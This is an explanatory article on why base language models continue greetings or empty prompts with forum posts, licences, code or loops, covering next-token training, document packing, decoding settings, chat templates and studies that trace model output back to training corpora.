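# Why base language models drift into strange text, and how web data and its processing explain it

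## What is a base model and how does it produce text?

A base model is a language model that has learned only to continue text. Its developers train it on a very large amount of writing, mostly from the web, and stop before the further training that would turn it into an assistant such as ChatGPT. Given a greeting or an empty prompt, it may produce a forum post, an advertisement, a software licence, a stream of abuse or the same phrase over and over. These outputs result partly from the prompt and the procedure that picks words using the model's next-token predictions, and partly from the web pages in the training data and how developers processed them.

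### Tokens and next-token prediction

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are usually words or parts of words. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives the example of "un", "der" and "stand", fragments that a model can recombine to handle words that were rare in its training data. Developers first build a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and then train a predictor on its output (*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, 2026). The tokenizer's vocabulary is large. For Beam, an open model from Reflection AI, it has 151,936 entries (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

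Given a sequence of tokens, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary being the next one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which an illustrative model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after "So long and thanks for". To generate text, a program picks one token according to some rule, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so the model's earlier output becomes part of its input.

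The probability of a whole text is the product of these single predictions:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ is the first token, and the bar means "given". Suppose, with invented numbers, that one document in a thousand opens with "Hello", that "everyone" follows that opening 45% of the time, and that a comma comes next in half of those cases. The probability of the opening "Hello everyone," is then 0.001 × 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.000225. No text precedes the first token, so a model can estimate the first factor properly only if its training included the places where documents begin.

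### The training loss

During pretraining the model receives real text and, at each position, predicts the token that comes next. No person has to label anything, because the text supplies the right answer. The penalty at one position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, and the training loss is the average over all T positions in a sequence:

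L = −(1/T) × Σ log P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to reduce the loss slightly.

Suppose a corpus contains the words "The capital of Australia is" a thousand times, followed by "Canberra" 700 times and by "Sydney" 300 times, and each city is one token. A model that assigns 0.7 to Canberra and 0.3 to Sydney has an average loss of 0.61 on the city token. A model that assigns 0.99 to Canberra, the correct answer, and 0.01 to Sydney has an average loss of 1.39, more than twice as high, because each of the 300 sentences with Sydney has a loss of 4.61. The loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the frequencies in the corpus. This holds for any context and any set of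 continuations, and the formula has no term for whether a continuation is false or rude. If hostile replies follow a certain kind of forum post in the corpus, the predictions with the lowest loss give such replies a probability equal to their frequency there.

Statisticians call this task density estimation. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would avoid errors but fail at this task. It argues that some errors come from fitting the distribution of the text. The earlier *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) reached a related result, that a model which predicts well enough may need post-training to make it invent less about arbitrary facts that tend to appear only once in its data.

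A base model imitates its training text only approximately. Most long contexts never recur exactly, so the model has to generalise from similar ones, and its output also tends to vary less than the training text. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (Wu and Farnia, 2026) took prefixes of three to five tokens from the training data of three open model families, OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo, and compared the real continuations with the models' own. It measured variety with an entropy score that can be read as an effective number of distinguishable continuations. For OLMo, the score was 339 in the training text, 297 when sampling directly from the model's probabilities, and 219 when always choosing the most likely token. Output from the other two families also varied less than their training text. The continuations were only two to four tokens long, so the experiment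 doesn't show whether whole documents lose variety to the same degree.

### From web pages to training sequences

The corpus begins as a crawl, in which a program follows links across the web and stores the pages it finds. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of these pages. They extract the text from the HTML, remove duplicates, filter for quality and safety, and mix in code, books and reference works. For Beam, Reflection AI started with 245 billion raw pages from Common Crawl and other suppliers. Removing exact copies alone reduced these to 97 billion documents. The finished mixture, with code and scientific material added, held 13.7 trillion distinct tokens. The company repeated some sources, so the model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. English web pages made up 35% of that training text and code slightly more, which differs from the proportions a reader would find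 online. A base model learns to imitate this mixture, so it reflects the web as its developers have filtered and reweighted it.

Documents differ in length, while training runs most efficiently on sequences of one fixed length. Developers therefore commonly join the documents end to end, put a special separator token after each, and cut the resulting string at regular intervals. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling*, illustrate the cutting with five documents of 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens and a sequence length of 8, leaving separators aside:

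- The first sequence holds the first 8 tokens of the first document.
- The second holds that document's last 6 tokens and the first 2 of the next.
- The third holds the remaining 5 tokens of the second document and the first 3 of the third.
- The last holds the final 2 tokens of the third document and both short documents whole.

The cuts split three of the five documents, and three of the four sequences start partway through a document. Ding and colleagues argue that such cuts separate statements from the context that supports them. When they packed documents to avoid unnecessary cuts, fabrications that contradict or go beyond the supplied text fell by up to 58.3%. Sequences cut this way also contain a lot of text without its title or first line, so a model trained on them won't necessarily treat a prompt with no separator in front of it as the start of a document.

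The separator marks the beginning of a document. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on sequences of 2,048 tokens that could hold several documents, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The model could use earlier documents in a sequence when predicting later ones, and only an end-of-text token between them indicated that they were unrelated. The model also had to predict the first token after each separator, so it learned how often documents in its corpus open in one way or another. This makes unconditional generation possible, in which the model produces a document given only a token that marks a new one.

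Some developers now add a mask that stops the model from using anything outside the current document. According to *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026), the developers of Llama 3 found that such masks had limited impact in standard pretraining, and the developers of DeepSeek-V3 don't use them. Reflection AI used a mask for Beam and also left the first token of each new document out of the loss. *Screening Is Enough* (2026) describes a set-up in which no position has that token as a target, because the first token of an unrelated document is not a meaningful continuation of the previous one. With either method, pretraining never directly fits the probabilities of a document's first token, so the first token of an unconditional sample is weaker evidence about the corpus than it would be for GPT-3.

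### Choosing the next token

A trained model produces a probability for each possible next token, and a separate rule, the decoding method, uses these probabilities to choose one. The table uses an invented model with a vocabulary of five tokens, which has just received "Hello". The second column gives the model's own probabilities, and the columns after it show how each decoding setting changes them.

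| Next token | Model's probabilities (temperature 1) | Greedy decoding | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Nucleus sampling, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| everyone | 0.450 | 1 | 0.631 | 0.328 | 0.500 |
| world | 0.300 | 0 | 0.281 | 0.268 | 0.333 |
| again | 0.150 | 0 | 0.070 | 0.190 | 0.167 |
| Kitty | 0.070 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.129 | 0 |
| 1998 | 0.030 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.085 | 0 |

Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, here "everyone", so the same prompt gives the same text each time. Jurafsky and Martin note that this text tends to be generic and often repetitive. An alternative is to draw a token at random according to the probabilities in the second column, so that "1998" is chosen about 3% of the time.

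Temperature changes the odds before the draw. The model first computes a raw score uᵢ for each token i, and the usual formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities. A temperature τ divides every score beforehand:

Pᵢ = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

This is equivalent to raising each original probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to total 1. At a temperature of 0.5 the power is 2. The squares are 0.2025, 0.09, 0.0225, 0.0049 and 0.0009, which add up to 0.3208, and dividing 0.2025 by 0.3208 gives "everyone" its 0.631. At a temperature of 2 the power is one half, which brings the probabilities closer together and makes "1998" nearly three times as likely as before. As the temperature approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding, and at very high temperatures all five tokens become about equally likely.

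Nucleus sampling removes the unlikely tokens altogether. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) defines the nucleus as the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share p. With p at 0.8, "everyone" and "world" add up to only 0.75, so the nucleus also includes "again", which brings the total to 0.90. The last column shows the three probabilities divided by 0.90. The nucleus is smaller when the prediction is more certain. If "everyone" had a probability of 0.85, it would be the only candidate.

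Some decoding methods cut off unlikely tokens because a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of them at each step, and although each has a tiny probability, together they come up often enough to spoil a text. If a model had a 3% chance of an odd choice at every step, a passage of 100 tokens would have about a 95% chance of containing at least one. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical justification for the cutoff by showing that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every token drawn is one that could truly occur in that place. A strange sample from a base model is hard to interpret without its decoding settings. In the example above, "Hello 1998" is fairly ordinary at temperature 2 but cannot happen under nucleus sampling at 0.8.

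### Post-training and the chat template

Post-training further changes the parameters of the finished base model. Jurafsky and Martin divide it into two stages. Instruction tuning keeps the same loss but trains the model on instructions, each followed by a suitable response. Preference alignment then uses pairs of responses, one of them marked as better, usually by a person, and trains the model to make the preferred kind more likely. The model still receives a conversation as a single string of tokens, so a chat template adds special markers to show where the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's message and the assistant's reply each begin. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a question about the capital of France comes after a system marker, an instruction to be helpful and concise, and a user marker.

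A base model can also answer questions when the answer is a likely continuation of the text. If the text so far is "Q:", a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, and "A:", then "Charles" is a likely next token. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with two phrasings of one request in its explainer on next-word prediction. Code would naturally follow "Now I will write a Python function to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit", but a base model would probably give no useful answer to "Please write a Python function" for the same conversion. Mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected data, can reduce this difference.

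When someone types "Hello" into a chat product, the model receives the system marker, the developer's instructions, the user marker, "Hello", and then the marker that opens the assistant's reply. In post-training, strings like this were followed by a helpful assistant's reply, so the model gives such replies nearly all the probability. A base model receives only "Hello", sometimes preceded by a separator. That string contains no instructions and no sign that a second speaker should reply. At most, it is the first word of an unknown kind of document, so the model spreads its probability over the many ways a document might continue.

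## What does a base model write when it is given a greeting or nothing at all?

In *Before and After Alignment*, the blogger Shimo4228 describes typing "こんにちは", Japanese for "hello", into the base version of the language model Mistral 7B. The model repeated the greeting, then wrote in English, "hi everyone and welcome back to another anime review!" and praised the first episode of *Yuru Camp*. The post-trained version returned the greeting and asked how the user was.

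The blogger's other prompts led to similar results. Given a question about the ultimate truth of the universe in "Q:" and "A:" format, the base model answered it and then wrote more questions and answers. Given some lines from a Linux terminal, it invented file names and began to write out a Python script. When asked in Japanese for a way to destroy the world, it produced a fragment resembling Old Church Slavonic, followed by a formatted article about nuclear weapons and viruses.

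Shimo4228 shows one output per prompt and doesn't report the temperature, so the anime review may have been typical or rare. Only the post-trained version ran through a chat interface that adds a template, so the difference between the two versions' replies combines the effects of post-training and the template. The blogger suggests that anime blogs were common in the training data, but Mistral AI hasn't published that data, so nobody outside the company can check.

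No controlled study seems to have sampled many replies to "hello" from several base models and counted the types of document produced. The results would also depend on the model, since some recent base models answer a greeting much as an assistant would. The closest evidence comes from experiments that give a model no prompt, a single common word, or short sentences that name no particular topic.

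### Searching a training corpus for copied text

A licence or an advertisement in a model's output may be a copy of a training document or new text in the same style. To tell which, researchers have to search the whole training corpus, which can hold trillions of tokens. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) made this practical with a suffix array, a sorted index of every position in the corpus.

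Their toy example is the string "aabaca". It has six suffixes, one starting at each letter, and in alphabetical order these are "a", "aabaca", "abaca", "aca", "baca" and "ca". The suffixes that begin with "a" fill the first four places, so a program can count the four occurrences of "a" by finding only the first and last of these suffixes. The real index works the same way, with tokens instead of letters. Because the list is sorted, the program can discard half of the remaining entries at each step, so doubling the corpus adds only about one step. In a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, counting a passage took less than 20 milliseconds on average.

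The index also gives the longest match for a text that doesn't occur in full. The string "abb" is not in the example, but it would come between "abaca" and "aca" in the sorted list. It shares its first two letters with "abaca" and only the first with "aca", so its longest match is "ab".

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, used this index to build a tool that traces the outputs of OLMo models, whose developers at the Allen Institute for AI publish the training data. The tool searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds per output, in five steps:

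1. It finds every span of the output that occurs word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer match.
2. It keeps the most distinctive spans, which are usually long or contain uncommon words. The number it keeps is 5% of the number of tokens in the output.
3. It retrieves up to ten training documents for each of these spans.
4. It merges spans that overlap.
5. It ranks the documents by how relevant they are to the prompt and the output.

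Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that a match with a document doesn't show that the document caused the output. Exact matching can also miss copies with small changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the same procedure on code with renamed variables and functions. Every new name breaks a match, and the short fragments that remain occur in many unrelated files. For passages of more than 15 tokens, the procedure scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than another tracing method on a measure of how highly each ranked the true source.

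### Three base models and five kinds of prompt

Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, used this kind of search to compare what base models copy with and without a prompt. They chose three models with public training data:

- Comma has 7 billion parameters and learned from an openly licensed English collection whose sources come from Common Pile.
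- DFM Decoder is a version of Comma that its developers trained on another 30 billion tokens, two-thirds of them from the Danish corpus Dynaword and one-third from Common Pile.
- OLMo 3 has 32 billion parameters and learned from Dolma 3, a corpus of about 6 trillion tokens that comes mostly from the web.

Each model wrote under five conditions. In the first, it received only its start-of-document token. In the second, one of the 100 most frequent words in the language, such as "The", followed that token. The third condition used everyday sentences from Tatoeba, a collection written by volunteers, as prompts. The fourth used sentences from sources that resembled the training data but were not part of it. In the fifth, the model received the first 50 tokens of documents from its own training data. This method, called a prefix attack, is a standard test of whether a model can reproduce its training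 data.

The researchers removed any everyday or related sentence that appeared in full in the corpus, because it would have worked as a small prefix attack. Of the 2,000 ordinary English sentences from Tatoeba, 826 appeared in Dolma 3 and were removed.

Barmina and colleagues collected 10,000 outputs of up to 256 tokens for each condition, using a temperature of 0.7 and nucleus sampling at 0.95. They traced the outputs with their own open-source version of the OLMoTrace procedure. Short matches happen by chance. The researchers' prompt sentences weren't in the training data, yet on average they shared a run of 6.5 to 8 tokens with it. The researchers therefore focused on copied spans of at least 50 tokens (about 35 to 40 English words) and excluded spans that only repeat one phrase. They didn't measure how often new text of the same length matches by chance at this threshold, but they cite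 Cooper and colleagues (2026), who found that OLMo 2 32B reproduced 50-token passages from outside its training data in only 0.02% of cases, compared with 0.74% for passages from inside it.

The table gives the share of outputs that contained a copied span of at least 50 tokens. DFM Decoder appears twice because the researchers searched both of its corpora.

| Model and corpus | No prompt | One common word | Everyday sentence | Related sentence | Opening of a training document |
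|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, Common Pile | 17.7% | 10.9% | 0.9% | 2.1% | 13.6% |
| DFM Decoder, Common Pile | 1.9% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 11.4% |
| DFM Decoder, Dynaword | 11.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% | 2.8% | 10.1% |
| OLMo 3, Dolma 3 | 41.4% | 8.6% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 9.0% |

After an everyday sentence, fewer than 1% of outputs contained a long copy. In three of the four rows, the models copied about as often or more often with no prompt than after the opening of a real training document. The exception is DFM Decoder on Common Pile. Without a prompt, this model mostly wrote Danish, so its output shared little text with an English corpus. Prompting it with a single English word raised the share of outputs containing a long copy from 1.9% to 6.5%.

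The researchers express the comparison as a propensity score. If f_p is the rate of copying under an ordinary condition and f_c is the rate under the prefix attack, the score is

PM = f_p / (f_p + f_c)

A score of 0.5 means the two rates are equal. For OLMo 3, the score is 41.4 / (41.4 + 9.0) = 0.82 with no prompt and 0.8 / (0.8 + 9.0) = 0.08 after an everyday sentence. The score doesn't measure how much a model copies, so a model that copies 1% of the time under both conditions scores the same as one that copies 40% of the time under both.

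The strength of this result depends on the measure. With spans of 50 tokens, both OLMo 3 and Comma copied clearly more when unprompted than under the prefix attack. The study also measured near-verbatim recall, which is the share of an output's words that appear in the same order in a retrieved document, allowing small gaps. On this measure, the difference was statistically clear only for OLMo 3.

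Most of the outputs with a long copy combined copied spans with other text. In every row, fewer than 0.2% of unprompted outputs were at least 50 tokens long and appeared in full in a training document.

Repeated attempts also make a long copy easier to find. When the models wrote ten outputs for each everyday sentence, 3.3% to 7.2% of the sentences led to a long copy at least once. Someone who tries a prompt several times and posts the strangest result will therefore make copying look more common than it is.

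Unprompted output is not a representative sample of the training corpus either. If a model reproduced its corpus's mix of documents accurately, code should make up roughly the same share of its unprompted outputs as of its continuations of randomly chosen training documents. About 82% of OLMo 3's unprompted outputs looked like code, compared with 16% of its continuations. For Comma, the shares were 29% and 47%.

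The study doesn't establish why they differ. One possible cause is the temperature of 0.7, which favours openings that are already likely. Another is that some developers leave the first token of a document out of the training loss, as Reflection AI did for Beam, although the study doesn't show that OLMo 3 was trained this way. Decoding may also affect how much a model copies. Liu and colleagues compared text from several models with the Pile, an 825-gigabyte public corpus. More random sampling produced shorter matches, and greedy decoding produced longer matches than human writing did.

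### What the models copied

Barmina and colleagues inspected 100 matched outputs for each model and condition to see what the long copies contained. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, sorted the outputs into categories, and the researchers checked the results. Comma's unprompted outputs contained a long copied span in 94 of the 100 inspected cases. Of these 94, 50 included a licence or copyright notice and 47 looked like code, with some overlap. Others came from publishers' front matter, pages about citing a dataset and wiki maintenance pages. For OLMo 3, 72 of 100 were code or coding exercises. DFM Decoder's Danish copies were mostly formulaic notices of sales, rentals, auctions and estate settlements from 18th- and 19th-century newspapers.

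Adding a prompt changed the kind of text produced. After one common word, only 12 of the 97 long copies from OLMo 3 looked like code, and many of the others came from wiki pages, problem statements and reading-comprehension exercises. Everyday sentences sometimes led into Bible passages. Related sentences often led into the boilerplate of their genre. For example, a sentence from an academic text could lead into an open-access licence.

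The researchers first chose outputs that appeared in full in a training document, then those with the longest copied spans. The categories therefore describe the most extensive copying rather than the average output. The study has no figures for how often an unprompted model writes a forum post, an advertisement or a story.

Most of the copied passages occurred more than once in the training data. The researchers counted exact occurrences of the first 50 tokens of each long span. For unprompted outputs, the median was 25 occurrences for Comma, 18 for OLMo 3 and 4 for DFM Decoder's Danish text. The prefix attack shows the effect of repetition more directly. Comma reproduced a passage's true continuation in 0.9% of outputs when the passage occurred only once in the corpus and in 48.5% when it occurred at least ten times, although only 26 prompts fell into the second group.

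Repetition doesn't account for all the copying, because the models also copied passages that had no exact duplicates in the training data. If we count only spans whose opening occurred exactly once, Comma copied in 6.6% of unprompted outputs and in 5.1% of outputs after a training opening. For DFM Decoder on Dynaword, the figures were 4.6% and 3.8%.

This argument is weaker for OLMo 3. Only 0.4% of its outputs contained a long span with a single occurrence, whether it had no prompt or a training opening. Code also explains much of its high rate of copying. Excluding outputs that looked like code, its unprompted rate falls from 41.4% to 8.7%, which is still above the 6.3% for training openings. Counting exact occurrences can also make templated text look unique. Two newspaper notices that differ only in a name near the beginning would each count as occurring once. Exact duplicates therefore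 can't fully explain the results for Comma and DFM Decoder, but passages that occur many times with small changes might.

### Post-trained models without a chat template

Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, collected somewhat more outputs, let them run much longer and sorted them by topic. They used 16 post-trained models from four families: OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, and DeepSeek. They left out the chat template, so each model received only a short plain-text prompt.

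The 36 prompts named no topic. They included "Actually,", "Let's think step by step.", "I want to talk about something.", "This article presents" and single punctuation marks, but no greetings. Each model wrote 16,000 outputs, for a total of 256,000 across all models. Each output was up to 4,096 tokens long and was sampled at a temperature of 1.0 with nucleus sampling at 0.9. GPT-OSS-120B, a language model, assigned a topic to each output. Two other models agreed with its labels in 72% and 75% of the cases the researchers checked.

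The outputs covered subjects from law and cooking to archaeology, and the families differed:

- GPT-OSS wrote about programming in 27.1% of its outputs and mathematics in 24.6%. Much of the programming text dealt with difficult algorithm problems.
- Llama wrote literary text most often, in 9.1% of outputs, followed by psychology and philosophy among its other common subjects.
- DeepSeek wrote religious text in 4.6% of outputs, compared with 2.6% for Qwen, 1.9% for Llama and less than 0.05% for GPT-OSS.
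- Qwen often wrote multiple-choice exam questions, which Kwon and Zou suspect reflects a large amount of exam material in its training data.

The wording of the prompt still mattered, because even a prompt without a topic can suggest a kind of document. Openings such as "This study analyzes" led more often to text about medicine and biology, while punctuation marks and phrases such as "Well," led more often to mathematics and programming.

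These results are only indirect evidence about base models, because all 16 models had already been post-trained. Some outputs show signs of it. Polite phrases such as "feel free to" or "let me know" appeared in 27.8% of Qwen's repetitive outputs and 26.9% of GPT-OSS's. Post-training may also have strengthened the preferences for certain topics. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) compared a base model with its post-trained version on open requests such as "Think of a food", and the post-trained model concentrated on fewer choices in every subject area tested. The base versions of Llama or Qwen might therefore write about a wider range of topics than Kwon and Zou found.

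The experiment isolates the chat template as one part of the difference between a base model and a chat product. Given "Let's think step by step." inside a chat template, the models often replied with a question about what the user wanted to think through. Without the template, the same models continued the text as a document. Post-trained models without the template therefore show some of the behaviour that people associate with base models.

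Kwon and Zou also measured how often the outputs collapsed into repetition. They counted an output as degenerate if a phrase of at least 10 characters occurred at least five times in a row and the repeated part made up at least 5% of the text. Overall, 6.8% of outputs were degenerate, and the rate ranged from 1.9% for DeepSeek to 10.3% for Qwen. More than 96% of the loops continued until the output reached its maximum length. Some repeated code formatting or polite closing remarks. One Llama output repeated a request to follow someone on Facebook, Twitter and Instagram, with links to the accounts.

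The loops tended to start late, on average after about 3,000 characters for DeepSeek and almost 7,000 for GPT-OSS. The outputs in the study by Barmina and colleagues stopped at 256 tokens, or roughly 1,000 characters of English, so that study would have missed most loops of this kind. Even so, when Comma was prompted with everyday sentences, 130 of its 10,000 outputs contained a matching span of at least 50 tokens, and in 36 of those outputs every such span was a loop.

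### Four kinds of strange output

People describe several different things as strange output from a base model, and they need separate explanations.

An unexpected genre is ordinary text of a kind the user didn't want, such as the anime review. The text may be fluent and entirely new. Copying probably explains few of these cases, since long copied passages appeared in fewer than 1% of outputs when the prompt was an everyday sentence.

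When the models had no prompt, they often produced copied boilerplate, which is text reproduced from the training data, such as a software licence, a newspaper notice or a standard coding exercise. A reader may recognise a licence, but only a search of the corpus can confirm that the wording is a copy.

Fringe content resembles spam, pornography, hate forums, conspiracy sites and other sources that most readers would avoid. Neither of the two large experiments counted it, but other researchers have measured how often models write toxic text without a prompt. The article about destroying the world is weak evidence because the user asked for that subject.

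Loops are repetitions of the same phrase or symbol, and they can begin in any genre. A program can detect them from the output alone.

One output can belong to more than one of these categories. The Llama output with the social media links was a loop, and the phrase it repeated looks like a web page footer. A model could also copy a passage from a hate forum word for word, which would make the output both fringe content and a copy.

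## Why does a greeting lead to a forum post, an advertisement or a story?

Many kinds of document open with "Hello", but few of them include a reply from a second person. A model that has learned how documents continue will therefore tend to follow a greeting with a forum introduction, a sales letter or a video transcript. More precisely, a model that has fitted its corpus well behaves as if it first inferred what kind of document it was in and then continued that document, though it may have no separate step for the inference.

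### A sum over document types

Let x be the prompt and y a possible continuation, and suppose that every document in the corpus belongs to exactly one type k. The probability that a document opens with x and continues with y is then a sum over the types:

P(x, y) = Σₖ P(k) × P(x | k) × P(y | x, k)

P(k) is the share of documents that belong to type k, and P(x | k) is the share of those documents that open with the prompt. The last factor is how often such documents go on with y. Dividing both sides by P(x) gives the probability of the continuation:

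P(y | x) = Σₖ P(k | x) × P(y | x, k)

Each type now has a weight, P(k | x), which Bayes' rule supplies:

P(k | x) = P(x | k) × P(k) / Σⱼ P(x | j) × P(j)

A document type gets a large weight if it is common in the corpus and its documents often open with the prompt. The table shows the weights for "Hello" in an invented corpus. The remaining 62% of documents in that corpus never open with "Hello".

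| Document type | Share of corpus | Share that open with "Hello" | Product | Weight after "Hello" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum introductions | 2% | 5% | 0.1% | 33.3% |
| Marketing letters | 1% | 10% | 0.1% | 33.3% |
| Blogs and transcripts | 5% | 2% | 0.1% | 33.3% |
| Encyclopedia articles | 30% | 0.001% | 0.0003% | 0.1% |

Encyclopedia articles are 15 times as common as forum introductions but 5,000 times less likely to open with "Hello", so almost none of the documents that open with "Hello" are encyclopedia articles. If a model fitted this corpus exactly and were sampled at a temperature of 1, about a third of its continuations of "Hello" would be forum introductions, a third marketing letters, and a third blog posts or transcripts.

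Each new word changes the weights, so a single sample doesn't blend the three. Suppose "everyone" comes next in 40% of the forum introductions that open with "Hello", 4% of the letters and 36% of the blogs and transcripts. The model then gives "everyone" a probability of about 27%. Once the program draws that word, the weights become 50%, 5% and 45%. If "welcome back" follows, almost all the weight moves to transcripts. After a Japanese greeting, Mistral 7B wrote an anime review that opened with much the same words.

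### Adding a title, a speaker label or a web address

Text before the greeting is also evidence of the document's type. The next table uses the same invented corpus, with one of three additions before "Hello". Each cell gives how many documents per million of that type open with the whole prompt, followed by the resulting weight.

| Document type | Title: "New members" | Speaker label: "HOST:" | An encyclopedia's web address |
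|---|---|---|---|
| Forum introductions | 5,000; 99.0% | 5; 0.1% | 1; 0.6% |
| Marketing letters | 50; 0.5% | 10; 0.1% | 1; 0.3% |
| Blogs and transcripts | 10; 0.5% | 2,000; 99.8% | 1; 1.6% |
| Encyclopedia articles | 0; 0% | 0; 0% | 10; 97.4% |

These prompts are all rare, but only the proportions between document types matter. The web address raises the encyclopedia's weight from 0.1% to 97.4%, so the model would probably continue with an article about the word "hello" or a song of that name. An opening quotation mark before the greeting would similarly favour fiction, since novels put greetings inside dialogue.

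Recent theoretical work describes prompts in similar terms. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) uses the same kind of weighted sum, in which features of the prompt, such as a word or a layout pattern, are cues to the task behind it. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a prompt's ambiguity as the uncertainty that remains about that task. "Hello" alone is highly ambiguous by this definition, and adding "HOST:" before it makes it much less ambiguous.

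### Why greetings rarely get an answer in web text

A greeting in speech, a text message, an email or a private chat usually gets a reply. Web crawlers collect few of these exchanges, because they store pages that anyone can open, while private messages are behind logins and most speech is never written down. On public pages, a greeting usually introduces a longer passage by one writer. Even when someone replies to a forum introduction, the reply comes after the whole post.

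Suppose private conversations make up 0.01% of the documents in the invented corpus, and 30% of them open with "Hello". Their weight after the greeting would be only 1%, although they open with it more often than any other type. If they made up 1% of the corpus, their weight would be about 50%.

Real corpora don't come with a count of private conversations, but lists of their sources give some indication. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) lists the 50 websites that supply the most documents to DCLM, a filtered web corpus. English Wikipedia comes first with 0.256% of documents, followed by the programming site Stack Overflow with 0.240% and *The Guardian* with 0.207%. A fan fiction archive is fifth. The list also includes forums such as Mumsnet and Reddit, but no messaging service. These 50 sites supply only about 4% of the documents.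 The rest come from many smaller sites that the list doesn't cover, though those pages also come from a public crawl.

Some public text does contain greetings that get a reply, such as film scripts, interviews and chat logs. These formats usually mark who is speaking, so a "Hello" with no speaker label or quotation mark is less likely to come from one of them than "HOST: Hello" is.

### Evidence from examples in the prompt

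The idea that a model infers a hidden property of its text became influential as an explanation of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with a prompt stating that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, followed by "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. Short biographies on the web often give a person's nationality after their name, so a model that has inferred this pattern can complete the prompt.

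In their theory, each document has a hidden concept that governs which tokens follow which, and the prediction is a weighted sum over concepts like the one above. The weight of a wrong concept shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate. If every example is half as likely under a rival concept as under the right one, ten examples reduce the rival's relative weight by a factor of 1,024. Xie and colleagues prove that the right concept eventually dominates the sum if the evidence in each example outweighs the confusion from joining unrelated examples. A one-word greeting, by contrast, contains too little evidence to rule out many types of document.

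"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" tested its theory on an artificial corpus of 1,000 documents generated from five concepts. Models trained on this corpus were more accurate when the prompt contained more or longer examples. In-context learning failed when the corpus had only one concept or when its tokens followed each other at random. The models therefore needed several distinct kinds of document in the corpus to learn to tell them apart.

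The experiment also shows where the theory is incomplete. The models failed on prompts from concepts that were absent from the corpus, and a user can easily write a prompt that resembles no training document. The proofs also assume that the model fits its corpus perfectly. In one comparison, models with 12 and 16 layers had almost the same loss (1.42 and 1.43), but the 12-layer model was right in 84.6% of cases and the 16-layer model in 88.7%. Two models can therefore predict text about equally well on average but differ in how well they use the evidence in a prompt. The concepts in the experiment were also simple statistical rules, much simpler than genres such as the sales letter.

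### Training with the source attached

Developers can test the account on real text by telling the model where each document came from. In an early example, *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters and put a code for the source, such as "Wikipedia", "Horror" or "Reviews", in front of every training sequence. The user can then choose the document type with a code, so the model doesn't have to infer it from the prompt.

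The prompt "A knife" led to a story with a scream and a weeping spider under the Horror code, and to a product review with a rating of 4.0 under the Reviews code. Invented web addresses also affected the output. Given a CNN address about a US president meeting a British prime minister, the model wrote about Bush and Blair when the address contained the year 2007, and about Trump and May when it contained 2018. An address ending in "star-spotted" led to astronomy news when the domain was CNN's, and to a sighting of Winona Ryder when it was an entertainment site's. *Beyond URLs* (2025) notes that the domain name usually indicates a page's format and quality, while the rest of the address indicates its topic. Keskar and colleagues' examples fit this, but they are selected outputs, so they don't show how reliably the codes worked.

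Keskar and colleagues also ran the calculation in reverse, using Bayes' rule to rank the sources most likely to contain a given sentence. Reddit's legal advice forum ranked first for "My landlord is suing me for unpaid rent". The ranking was sensitive to small details. The top source for "Global warming is a lie." was a forum for unpopular opinions, but without the full stop it was a forum for simple explanations. The researchers had to give every source the same prior probability, because using the sources' real shares of the corpus favoured the largest ones too heavily.

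Most developers discard web addresses before training, so an ordinary base model learns about them mainly from links within the text. Gao and colleagues put the domain name in front of each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%, so that the model would also work without one. They tested whether an address could reduce harmful output. Each of their 1.6-billion-parameter models generated 4,096 short texts after a start-of-document token alone and another 4,096 after "en.wikipedia.org". A classifier scored the texts for toxicity.

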